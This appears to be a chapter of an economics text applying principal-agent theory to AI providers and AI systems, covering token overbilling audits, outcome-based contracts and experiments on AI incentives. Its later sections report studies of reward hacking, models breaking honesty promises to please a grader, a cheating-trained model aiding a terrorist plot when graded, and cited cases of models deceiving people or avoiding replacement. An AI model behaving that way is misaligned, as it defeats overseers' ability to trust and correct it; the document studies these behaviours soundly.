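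A third possibility is that people who mind risk less take the riskier jobs. Suppose a cautious tenant with r = 0.05 farms a sheltered field where the harvest has a standard deviation of 20, and a less cautious one with r = 0.01 farms an exposed field where it is 40. With c = 0.02 as before, the best shares are 71% and 76%, so the tenant on the riskier field has stronger incentives even though both landlords follow the formula. Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini found evidence of such matching between tenants and crops in fifteenth-century Tuscany.

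Matching of this kind can badly distort an estimate of the agency cost. The bold tenant's risk premium is 4.6, but an economist who assumed he was as cautious as his neighbour would estimate it at 23.

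## Contracts for buying work from AI providers

When a hospital pays an AI company to summarise medical notes, the hospital is the principal and the company is the agent. The language model is a tool that the company runs. The company has ordinary costs and wants a profit. The hospital can read the summaries but can't see which model wrote them or how much computing went into them. This is the landlord's problem of hidden action, except that the principal writes the contract in the theory, while AI providers usually set the terms themselves. Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that this leaves customers with little leverage.

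### What payment per token rewards

Providers usually charge a fixed price per token, a unit of text that may be a word, part of a word or a symbol. Suppose a provider charges 3 cents per thousand tokens and spends 1 cent generating them. It earns 2 cents per thousand whether or not the customer benefits, so it earns twice as much from a 2,000-token answer as from a 1,000-token answer with the same content. If a cheaper model costs 0.2 cents per thousand tokens, the provider can earn 2.8 cents by secretly using it instead. Even good models sometimes give bad answers, so the customer may attribute a poor one to chance.

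The provider can also bill for more tokens than the model generated. A model can write "Damascus" as two tokens or as four, and the customer sees the same word either way. Some models produce hidden reasoning, which customers pay for but cannot read.

Velasco and colleagues simulated a provider that overreported tokens but had to publish the model's token probabilities, so customers could challenge an implausible bill. With the small model Llama 3.2 1B, the provider could still overcharge by up to 11.2%. The figure fell to 1.8% or 0.28% when the model could choose only from more likely tokens. The simulations used a setting that makes the model's output unusually varied, and they don't show whether any provider has overcharged in this way.

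Competition may make the problem worse. If a provider advertises a price per token 20% below its rival's and reports 25% more tokens, it earns the same on each answer and attracts more customers.

Charging by the character removes the incentive to overreport tokens, because the number of characters doesn't depend on how the provider divides the text. Velasco and colleagues prove that this is the only pricing that does so when the bill is a sum of separate prices for each token. The provider can keep its average profit margin, although it will earn less on text with few characters per token. But it still earns more from longer answers and saves money by running a cheaper model.

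### What an audit can detect

Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed an audit for overreported tokens. The auditor estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for each answer and compares the estimate with the bill. She keeps a score that starts at 1, and after each answer she multiplies it by

1 + λ × (tokens billed − tokens expected)

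where λ is a small number that controls how much each answer counts. An honest provider's bills fall above and below the estimate, so its score has no tendency to rise, and the chance that it ever passes 20 is at most 5%. For Llama 3.2 1B, λ was 0.07. If every bill were exactly one token too high, the score would pass 20 after 45 answers. With three extra tokens it would take 16.

In simulations, the audit caught cheating providers within about 70 answers and never flagged an honest one. The audit can also use old bills, so a provider can't avoid detection by becoming honest when the audit begins. But the auditor needs the model's token probabilities, which an outsider can get for a model with public weights but usually not for a private one.

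It is harder to tell whether a provider has switched models. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several detection methods, mostly against providers that secretly serve a compressed version of the promised model. A compressed version stores the model's numbers less precisely and is cheaper to run.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's style | 49% to 52% accuracy, no better than guessing |
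| Ask the model what it is | At best, the answers give its family and developer |
| Run a standard test of knowledge | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2%, its compressed version 77.8% |
| Compare large samples of answers statistically | No better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from the compressed model |
| Compare token probabilities | The strongest software method, but the provider must disclose them and the auditor needs her own copy of the model |
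| Run the model on secure hardware that certifies it | Strong proof, for less than 3% of a busy server's output |

Larger differences are easier to find. The same kind of classifier had earlier reached about 98% accuracy in distinguishing models from different families, and about 80% for models of different sizes from one family. The secure hardware works only if the provider agrees to install it, and the customer must then trust the hardware's manufacturer. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) extends this work to services that relay requests to other companies' models. In a benchmark of 16 models, its method also estimates the share of requests a service diverts.

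The substitutions that are hardest to detect may also do the least harm. If a provider substitutes a compressed model that scores 0.4 points lower on a knowledge test, the customer has little reason to pay much for an audit, unless the compressed model is worse at something the test doesn't cover.

There is little evidence that providers deliberately substitute one model for another. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) describe falls in quality as well documented. One of the two studies they cite tracked changes in ChatGPT over time, and the other compared providers' output with reference models, but neither kind of difference proves intent. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several providers and to their own copies of the same models, with random sampling switched off. The outputs never matched exactly, which they attributed to differences in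 hardware and software.

### Turning a test into a payment

A customer who can't prove which model the provider used can still pay more for good results. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) shows that the best way to do this is to base the payment on a statistical test of whether the provider used the better model.

Let b be the most that the provider could save by using a cheaper model. Let T be the chance that an answer from the promised model passes the test, and F the chance that an answer from the cheaper model does. If the provider can't pay fines,

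lowest average payment = b/(1 − F/T)

lowest maximum payment = b/(T − F)

A customer who wants to pay the least on average chooses the test with the smallest F/T, while one who wants to limit the largest payment chooses the test with the largest T − F. The landlord's harvest is such a test. With T = 0.8, F = 0.4 and b = 10, the formulas give an average payment of 20 and a bonus of 25.

If the provider has several cheaper models, the test has to work against the one that is hardest to tell from the promised model. The customer needs to know only an upper limit on how much the provider could save by using a cheaper model, not what each model costs to run, which matters because providers rarely reveal their costs.

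Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for three sizes of Llama 2 from published test scores and estimated electricity costs. For conversation, another model graded each answer from 1 to 10, and they considered only contracts in which pay never falls as the grade rises. The contract with the lowest average payment averaged $4.19 per million tokens and paid up to $10.60. Another contract lowered the maximum to $6.16 but raised the average to $4.73. This second contract paid nothing for the worst answers, a basic rate for most and extra for the best. If the customer knew only a range for the provider's costs, the lowest average payment rose by 15%.

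In a comparison of two sets of programming problems, ensuring that the provider used the largest model cost more for the easier set, because smaller models did nearly as well on it. A customer in that position should consider openly buying the smaller model at a lower price, just as the landlord is sometimes better off accepting careless farming.

### Inspecting only some answers

A better test costs money too. In Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, the customer first gets a rough signal of quality for free, then decides whether to pay for a closer look. (What people spend on reviewing AI output is a separate matter.)

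The cost of inspection can equal the entire surplus. In one example, a good model costs the provider 1 to run and is worth 2 to the customer, while a bad model costs nothing and is worth nothing. The first-best surplus is therefore 1. The customer can't tell the models apart from the free signal, but an inspection costing 1 shows for certain which one the provider used. To get the good model, she has to pay 1 for the inspection and 1 to the provider, which leaves her with nothing. Her agency cost is the whole surplus, all of which is spent on inspection and none of which goes to the provider.

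She could try inspecting at random and paying only when she finds the good model:

| Chance of inspection | Payment if she finds the good model | Average spending on inspection | Customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The provider expects to receive 1 in every row, so it is willing to run the good model. The customer can get as close as she likes to the first best but never reach it, as with Mirrlees's enormous fines. Saig and colleagues doubt that anyone would use such contracts, which need a customer with an unlimited budget and a provider that doesn't mind risk.

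They consider two restrictions that rule these contracts out. Under the first, an inspection can only reduce the payment. In the example, a customer who inspects half the time must then promise 2 for a good answer she inspects and at least 2 for any answer she doesn't. The good model costs her 2 in payments and 0.5 in inspections, which is more than it is worth to her. Under the second, she can't commit to inspecting at random, so she inspects only if an uninspected answer would cost her at least 1 more than an inspected one. Under either restriction, a customer who wants the good model every time can do no better than inspect every answer, which leaves her with no gain.

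In practice the free signal is usually informative. Saig and colleagues calculated a contract from 805 test questions and three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The free signal was whether an answer ran to more than 250 characters. To inspect an answer, a person compared it with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the researchers assumed that an answer that won the comparison was worth $2 to the customer. Under the best contract, the customer inspects short answers and pays $0.47 for each one that wins, and pays $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. The customer keeps $1.00 per question, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt.

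These models were already several generations old in 2026, and the calculation used OpenAI's public prices as a stand-in for its costs. Answer length was informative partly because GPT-4o mini tended to write longer answers than the more expensive GPT-4o. A contract based on that pattern might not work for long. The calculation assumes that the provider can only choose among three models, but a real provider could also instruct a cheap model to write briefly, and length would then be a less reliable sign of which model the customer received.

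A second calculation used software repairs and more recent models, including GPT-5. The customer runs a few tests on the repaired code, then decides whether to run more. If tests are cheap, she should run more when the code passes all of the first ones. If they are more expensive, she should run more only when the code fails all of the first ones. If they are very expensive, she should stop after the first few.

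### Customers who can leave at any time

So far the contract has had a fixed length, but a customer can usually cancel a subscription or stop sending requests at any time. Velasevic and colleagues show that this freedom can make two natural ways of paying for performance fail.

A contract can pay the provider for each success. A customer who wants one bug fixed may leave as soon as it is fixed. The provider then receives one payment whichever model it uses, so however large the payment is, it will choose the model with the lower expected cost of reaching a success. On a public leaderboard for software repairs, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much. If one Sonnet attempt costs 1 unit, the provider can expect to spend 2 units to reach a success with Sonnet and 5.5 with Opus, so it will use Sonnet.

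Suppose instead that the customer pays only if every attempt succeeds. When the length of the contract is fixed, this secures the better model at the lowest average cost, because a long run of successes is the strongest evidence that the provider used it. But a customer may leave at the first failure. The provider then receives nothing, so it has no reason to pay for the better model.

The replacement is a single payment, made when the customer leaves, that depends on the whole record of successes and failures. The customer divides the probability of that record under the cheaper model by its probability under the promised one, and pays if the ratio is at most 1. In the Claude example, each success multiplies the ratio by 0.50/0.61, or 0.82, and each failure by 0.50/0.39, or 1.28, so the provider gets paid if at least 55.5% of its attempts have succeeded.

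The payment has to be large enough to outweigh the saving from the cheaper model whenever the customer leaves. Measured again in Sonnet attempts, the minimum is

| When the customer leaves | Extra cost of using Opus | Increase in the chance of payment | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one attempt | 2.4 | 11 points | 21 |
| At the first success | 3.5 | 11 points | 32 |
| At the first failure | 6.6 | 12 points | 54 |

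If a provider doesn't know which of these customers it has, the contract must promise it at least 54, or it may profit more from using the cheaper model. With that promise, a provider whose customer leaves at the first failure would receive about 20 on average for work costing 8.6. The payment needed also grows with the longest time the customer might stay.

Velasevic and colleagues prove that a contract of this form has the smallest possible maximum payment. It doesn't minimise what the customer pays on average, so her loss under it may be more than the agency cost. Under this contract, an honest provider that uses Opus for a single attempt fails, and goes unpaid, 39% of the time. The customer can loosen the cutoff so that an honest provider goes unpaid at most, say, 5% of the time, but she must then promise a larger payment.

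If the customer knows too little about the models to calculate the ratio, she can agree on a minimum success rate with the provider and keep a running score like the one in the token audit. The results come from proofs and from calculations using the leaderboard, which covered only 50 tasks. They assume that the provider fears the worst possible timing and the customer has enough bargaining power to set the terms.

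### What a share of the value costs the buyer

A provider also chooses how long a model works on each problem. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study a buyer who sees the quality of the result but not which model produced it or how many tokens it used. She pays the provider a fixed share of the result's value.

In their model, x tokens produce an accuracy of

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

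where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k measures how fast it gets there. Each extra token helps less than the one before. Let c be the cost of a token, with all money in units of what one percentage point of accuracy is worth to the buyer.

A provider that receives a share α adds tokens until the last one earns what it costs, so αMk·e^(−kx) = c. Write τ for c/(Mk), the share below which it isn't worth generating any tokens. Then

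x = ln(α/τ)/k and q = M(1 − τ/α)

The buyer keeps (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α), which is largest when α = √τ. At that share,

buyer keeps M(1 − √τ)²

provider's profit = M(√τ − τ + ½τ ln τ)

In the first-best outcome, the provider would use tokens as if it received the whole value. The surplus would be M(1 − τ + τ ln τ), and the buyer would receive all of it.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curve to Llama 3.2 3B on a set of mathematics problems and found M = 82 and k = 0.00473. They set the cost of a token at 0.02. If this is the only model available, and we ignore the tokens it uses before it can produce any answer, τ is 0.052 and the buyer's best share is 22.7%.

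| | First best | Best share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per question | 627 | 313 |
| Accuracy | 77.8% | 63.4% |
| Cost of tokens | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| Buyer keeps | 65.2 | 49.0 |
| Provider's profit | 0 | 8.1 |
| Surplus destroyed | 0 | 8.1 |

The buyer keeps 75% of the first-best surplus. The provider gets about 12% as rent, and about 12% is lost because the model stops working too soon. Together, these make an agency cost of 16.2, a quarter of the first-best surplus. Sreenivas and Larson count only the lost surplus as agency cost. The rent and the lost surplus are equal only because of the shape of this curve.

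The result depends on the cost of tokens, which Sreenivas and Larson chose to illustrate the model.

| Cost of a token | Buyer's best share | Buyer keeps | Provider's profit | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 11% | 84% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.02 | 23% | 75% | 12% | 12% |
| 0.08 | 45% | 64% | 18% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the first-best surplus. As tokens become so expensive that hardly any are worth buying, the split approaches a half for the buyer, a quarter for the provider and a quarter lost, as in the linear model of the Ugandan farms.

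As with the sale of the harvest, there would be no agency cost if a provider able and willing to take the risk paid the buyer 65.2 in advance and kept the whole value. A buyer with many questions could instead base payment on overall accuracy. The answer to a single question is either right or wrong, so she can do no better than pay for right answers. Over thousands of questions, luck averages out, and she can infer from the accuracy how many tokens the provider used. If she paid slightly more than 12.5 per question when accuracy was close to 77.8%, and nothing when it was well below that, she would keep nearly all of the 65.2.

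The buyer is worse off if the provider can also use a smaller model, such as Llama 3.2 1B, whose tokens cost a quarter as much. With start-up tokens now included, the provider would earn more by using the small model at a share of 22.7%. Sreenivas and Larson calculate that it switches to the larger model only when its share reaches about 37%.

| | Only the larger model | Both models |
|---|---|---|
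| Buyer's best share | 23% | 37% |
| Buyer keeps | 49 | 45 |
| Provider's profit | 5 | 14 |
| Surplus destroyed | 8 | 3 |

The first-best surplus is 62 in both columns. The buyer pays a larger share to prevent the switch, which also makes the provider use more tokens. The buyer's agency cost therefore rises, although less of the surplus is wasted.

Sreenivas and Larson tested the theory with learning programs as buyer and provider. The simulated provider ran real models on real questions and learned by trial and error which model and how many tokens to use. It usually switched models at a share within 10% to 15% of the predicted one, and the simulated buyer settled near the theory's recommended share.

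### When the buyer has the private information

A provider often doesn't know how much accuracy is worth to each customer. The provider is then the principal, and the customer is the agent with hidden knowledge. Sreenivas and Larson avoid this problem by assuming that everyone knows the value of the task. They cite work by Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin on menus that sort customers by their needs.

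The miller's method shows roughly how such a menu works. Suppose a provider sells token budgets for the larger Llama model, again without start-up tokens. One percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 to half the customers and 0.75 to the rest, and the provider can't tell the two groups apart.

| | Keen customer | Less keen customer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens if the provider knew | 627 | 566 |
| Tokens on the best menu | 627 | 480 |
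| Price on the best menu | 59.4 | 55.2 |
| Customer's rent | 18.4 | 0 |

Like the miller, the provider reduces only the smaller order. Its profit averages 46.2, compared with 55.6 if it knew each customer's value. Of this 9.4 agency cost, 9.2 is rent and 0.2 is lost surplus. The larger plan is cheaper per token, so a single price per token couldn't produce the same result.

### Paying for outcomes in 2026

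In August 2026, Sreenivas and Larson still described payment per token as the standard. In October, Velasevic and colleagues described subscriptions and pay-as-you-go access as typical. Yuheng Bu and Yueyuan Ma argued in a 2026 position paper that prices for AI agents should depend more on outcomes, which suggests that most such prices did not. None of the papers on statistical, adaptive and anytime contracts tested its contract with a real provider and a paying customer.

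Outcome-based contracts require a measure of quality that both sides accept, and a customer or provider with a reason to propose them. Saig and colleagues suggest that the proposal could come from a customer large enough to negotiate its own terms, such as a big healthcare company, or from a provider that wants to attract customers with terms that suit them better. A proposal from the provider seems easier to arrange, because a provider that knows its model is good loses little by agreeing to go unpaid when the work is bad.

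## Experiments in which an AI system is the agent

A provider that bills for a good model and runs a cheap one is motivated by money, like any other company. The AI system that does the work is a less familiar kind of agent. Suppose a developer trains a system to repair software, and a user tells it what to repair. The developer and the user are both principals facing hidden action, because neither can follow everything the system does, and the system is their agent. But it lacks much of what made the tenant expensive to employ.

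### Which parts of the model carry over

| The tenant | An AI system | Effect on the agency cost |
|---|---|---|
| Care costs him 10 | Work uses computing, but someone else pays for it | No need to compensate the agent for effort |
| He has no savings, so the landlord can't fine him | It has no wealth, but it doesn't need pay either | No rent |
| He dislikes uncertain pay | Uncertain rewards make training slower | No risk premium |
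| He can take other work | It usually has nowhere else to go | No participation constraint |
| He wants money and less trouble | Training shapes what it pursues, and the result is hard to read | The principal may not know what she has to correct |
| A contract sets his pay | Rewards shape it in training, and instructions direct it afterwards | Depends on how well these describe the job |

The tenant's rent and risk premium both depend on k, his private cost of effort. If k is zero, both are zero, however poorly the principal can observe the work.

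In Baker's model, a distorted performance measure that ignores one of two equally valuable tasks wastes half the possible surplus. The same loss occurs with an AI system that doesn't mind the work, as long as the system puts its computing wherever the measure rises fastest and the cost of computing rises in the same way as the cost of effort in the model. The principal pays for the computing, just as the principal in Baker's model pays for effort by compensating the agent.

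### How a reward differs from a wage

A tenant takes care because he knows from his contract that care will earn him more, but an AI system can be trained with rewards without knowing that they exist. The developer scores the system's attempts at many tasks and adjusts it so that the behaviour that led to high scores becomes more common. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models this as selection, in which the developer keeps the model instances whose actions earn rewards and drops the rest.

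Suppose half of a system's repairs are careful. Careful repairs pass a test 80% of the time and careless ones 40%, the same probabilities as for the tenant's harvests. If the developer keeps only the repairs that pass, and the system learns to reproduce that mixture, the careful share rises to 67% after one round, 80% after two and 89% after three. The odds that a repair is careful double each round because careful repairs are twice as likely to pass. The tenant's bonus had to reach 25 to outweigh his trouble, but here any reward for passing is enough to make careful repairs more common.

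Selection also spreads habits that merely accompany success. Say that 60% of careful repairs and 20% of careless ones come with a confident summary, which the test ignores. The share with a summary starts at 40%, rises to 47% after one round and approaches 60%. In each round,

change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

which in the first round is 0.04/0.6. This is a simple form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates it with a small artificial system whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait that went with quality spread and one that went against it declined, although the reward took no account of either. A trait that no action displayed could not spread at all.

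### Is a reward function an incomplete contract?

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a developer choosing a reward to a principal writing a contract that cannot cover everything. Neither can foresee every situation, and covering more of them takes time and money. Just as a court can't enforce terms about facts it can't verify, a developer can't use a reward that no one knows how to teach a system. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system kept circling to hit the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

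Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are predictable and largely unavoidable, and that developers should therefore look for the best imperfect reward, as economists look for the best imperfect contract. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible prompt-answer pair.

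Contracts between people also rely on norms and penalties outside their terms. A mover paid a fixed sum per box will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract never mentions vases, because breaking it could bring a bill, dismissal or guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect any robust solution to need AI systems that can consult outside norms as people do.

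Language models learn many of these norms from human writing, so the vase is a weaker example than it was in 2018. But later training can work against those norms. If an automated scorer checks only whether a task is complete, it rewards completion even when a person would have wanted the system to stop.

A developer who could give an AI system her own preferences would need no incentive contract, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that she can give it only the objective she manages to state. If that objective differs from what she really wants, the system may do well on it at her expense, just as a self-interested agent would.

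Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, accept more of the objection. Most people dislike work, but developers might design systems that don't, and those systems wouldn't need to be monitored for shirking. But these systems are also opaque, so nobody can be sure what they are optimizing.

The objection therefore rules out the rent and the risk premium, but the developer still has to describe the job correctly and check what the system has learned. Some economic tools may help with the checking. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that human intervention is worse for a badly aligned system than for a well aligned one, so a system's willingness to ask for human input might reveal whether it is well aligned. But they note that a system could get around this test by asking only about decisions where it expects people to agree with it.

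### Payoffs stated in a prompt

Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson ran principal-agent games with language models in 2023. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested much newer models on Holmström's problem of moral hazard in teams, where each member bears the full burden of its own effort but receives only a share of what that effort produces.

In the basic game, two AI systems each face a choice in which one option is secretly unsafe. Each can discover the other's unsafe option, but only by giving up a private task worth 0.35 and paying a query cost. It can then post a warning. To isolate the incentive, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour so that a query always led to a team success worth 1. The system being tested received a share α of that, so it gained from querying only if

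α > 0.35 + query cost

At a query cost of 0.10, it needed a share above 45%, although a query was worth making for the team whatever the share.

Each model made 3,015 decisions. Three of the models switched close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra. The table shows how often they queried near that point.

| | Querying loses 0.05 | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 |
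|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

Other behaviour did not fit the theory. Fable 5 queried in 98% of the decisions where querying would lower its payoff. Opus queried in 46% of them, and more often when the loss was larger than 0.05. Both models could correctly say which action had the higher payoff. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritised keeping the partner from an unsafe choice. A principal might be glad to have such an agent, but she couldn't predict its behaviour from its stated payoff.

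The principal also could not rely on the same behaviour in a different setting. When both systems chose freely, Fable queried in only 6% of cases at a cost of 0.15, and its team never succeeded at any of the query costs. Sol was more cooperative. If its partner queries, a self-interested system should stop querying once the cost exceeds 0.15, but the two systems gain jointly from querying up to a cost of 0.30. Sol still queried 70% of the time at 0.30, and 4% of the time at 0.40.

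Malenfant also used a program that repeatedly revised a model's instructions and favoured versions that scored better. For the model Muse Spark 1.1, this raised team success from 22% to 100%, while queries fell from 51% to 0.3%. In these games the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, so the system could learn to avoid it without asking. When Malenfant changed which options were unsafe, success fell to 12.5% in one version and to zero in another. A principal who looked only at team success would have thought the systems had learned to cooperate.

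### Systems made of several models

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that the theory applies to any system in which one model hands out tasks to others. The models have private information, because each works from its own limited text, its parameters are hard to interpret, and its explanation of an answer may not match the reasoning that produced it. Their goals may also differ. The paper cites experiments, many of them simulated, in which models deceived people or acted to avoid replacement.

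Private information is clearly present in such systems, though their operator can often record messages and tool calls more cheaply than a landlord can watch a field. But Rauba and colleagues agree that private information does no harm if the models share a goal and report truthfully, a case closer to Marschak and Radner's theory of teams. Rauba and colleagues' argument therefore depends on conflicting goals, and Malenfant's results suggest that the extent of the conflict varies by model and setting.

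The usual remedy, a bonus for good results, is also harder to apply. A bonus works on an employee who wants money, but when one model supervises another, it would first have to be established whether promising a bonus changes the supervised model's behavior.

### Promises of a bonus

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested such a promise on 60 tasks whose answers a program could check. In some prompts, Su told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success, while the other prompts were neutral. Su also varied the resources, for a total of 240 runs.

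| Tasks completed correctly | Neutral prompt | Bonus prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, one attempt | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Larger model for valuable tasks, checking and a second attempt | 100% | 100% |

The 3.3-point difference in the first row could easily be chance (p = 0.62). A benefit would have been hard to detect, because the small model failed on only one of the four kinds of task. The second row doesn't isolate the effect of an incentive either, since a larger model and a second attempt would help without one.

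Su notes that "we cannot pay a language model", so the bonus was only words. The proposed alternative gives a long-running AI agent more computing power, better models and wider permissions as its verified record improves, and takes permissions away after failures. In a simulation, this approach raised the value produced per unit of cost from 7.1 to 16.7.

However, the simulation assumes that the agent chooses its effort partly for the bonus, so it does not show that AI systems respond to rewards. Even under this assumption, a 50% higher bonus rate had no clear effect on the return, and removing the benefits of long service lowered it by only 0.1%. Removing the procedure that matches resources to tasks cut the return to 3.6. Most of the gain thus came from matching resources to tasks, which would also help a system without preferences. Su warns that making continued operation valuable to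 an agent can also give it a reason to resist being shut down.

An experimenter who wants to test whether payment can make an AI system work honestly would need to offer something the system has been shown to pursue, and the system would need to believe the offer. A promised salary meets neither condition unless training has made the system act as if it wants one.

### When training creates a reward-seeker

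Training may well create a system that seeks the approval of whatever grades its work. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a system behaves exactly like one that follows the developer's intentions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their graders.

The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. They conveyed the preferences through training rather than a prompt because a model might disbelieve a prompt, or recognise a test and give the answer the testers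 seemed to want.

They compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that included no safety training.

| Promises broken | Model believes grader rewards completion | Model believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. In 14 other coding tests, the grader's preferences about matters such as programming style also came to influence the models more during training. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little during training. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

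So although a system in training has no wage to consider, training can produce one that acts on its beliefs about rewards, much as the tenant acts on his contract. Standard incentive theory then describes the system better than it did at the start of training. However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. It was a course project, so it is weaker evidence than the original study, but it suggests that reward-seeking is not an automatic result of training.

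Reward-seeking may spread because seeking the grader's approval works on many tasks. Suppose a developer divides the same amount of training among 100 kinds of task instead of 10. A trick that works on only one kind now earns rewards a tenth as often, while seeking approval can earn them as often as before. The toy model in *Physics of RL* therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, provides a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer could use such measurements to change the cause of an unwanted behaviour instead of penalising each instance of it.

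An experiment at Anthropic suggests that the effects of training can depend on the prompt. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. Outside graded tasks, this version behaved no worse than the ordinary one and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would give that kind of help when the prompt said that its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

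Models therefore respond to both kinds of incentive, but a reward in training changes a system whether or not the system understands it, while an incentive in a prompt has an effect only if training has made the system act on that kind of statement. Sol's payoffs specified which of two actions counted as better, so it may simply have been following instructions, and Su's bonus added no requirement that wasn't already in the task. The evidence that prompts can direct a model's effort is much stronger than the evidence that they can increase it. If a system behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour, its principal can rely on it only where it expects to be graded and the grader rewards the behaviour she wants.

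## What checking AI work costs in practice

A principal who can't trust an AI system to behave well when nobody is grading it must check its work or accept some errors. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, checking is monitoring, a provider's guarantee of the work is bonding, and the harm from bad work that gets through is residual loss.

### When delegation pays

Suppose a company wants a program that is worth 100 if it works. An employee would write it correctly for 45, leaving the company 55. An AI system charges 2 but gets the program wrong one time in ten. A faulty program is worthless, and it does harm of 400 if the company uses it. Review costs 15 and catches 70% of faulty programs. (All these numbers are invented.)

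If the company delegates without review, it keeps

0.9 × 100 − 2 − 0.1 × 400 = 48

With review, only 3% of programs are faulty and get through, so it keeps

0.9 × 100 − 2 − 15 − 0.03 × 400 = 61

Delegation therefore beats the employee only if the company reviews the work. In general, let e be the chance of an error, s the chance that review misses it, H the harm and m the cost of review. Review is worth paying for when

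e(1 − s)H > m

| What changes | AI without review | AI with review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 61 | AI with review |
| The AI system is free | 50 | 63 | AI with review |
| Review costs 25 | 48 | 51 | Employee |
| Review catches only 20% of errors | 48 | 41 | Employee |
| An error does harm of 50 | 83 | 71.5 | AI without review |
| The AI system errs one time in 50 | 88 | 78.6 | AI without review |

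The choice here depends on how often the AI system errs, how much harm an error does, and how reliably and easily someone can catch it, and hardly at all on the system's price.

### Reviewers who can't keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set them the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before merging it. By April 2026 the average active developer was proposing 44 changes a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

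The total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The table combines this growth with the study's review rates, so its counts are approximate.

| For every 100 changes in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
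| Reviewed by an AI system | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

After the target was set, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same author's other changes in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. The AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways the study couldn't measure, so AI may not have caused the whole delay.

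The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality did not fall. Developers may have used AI for the safer changes, and these measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Someone also has to notice a fault before a faulty change is reversed, and people were examining a smaller share of the code.

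Spending on the main AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. That comes to about $19 per change. If we assume, for illustration, that a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, $19 pays for less than 12 minutes of review, so a careful review can easily cost more than the AI system did.

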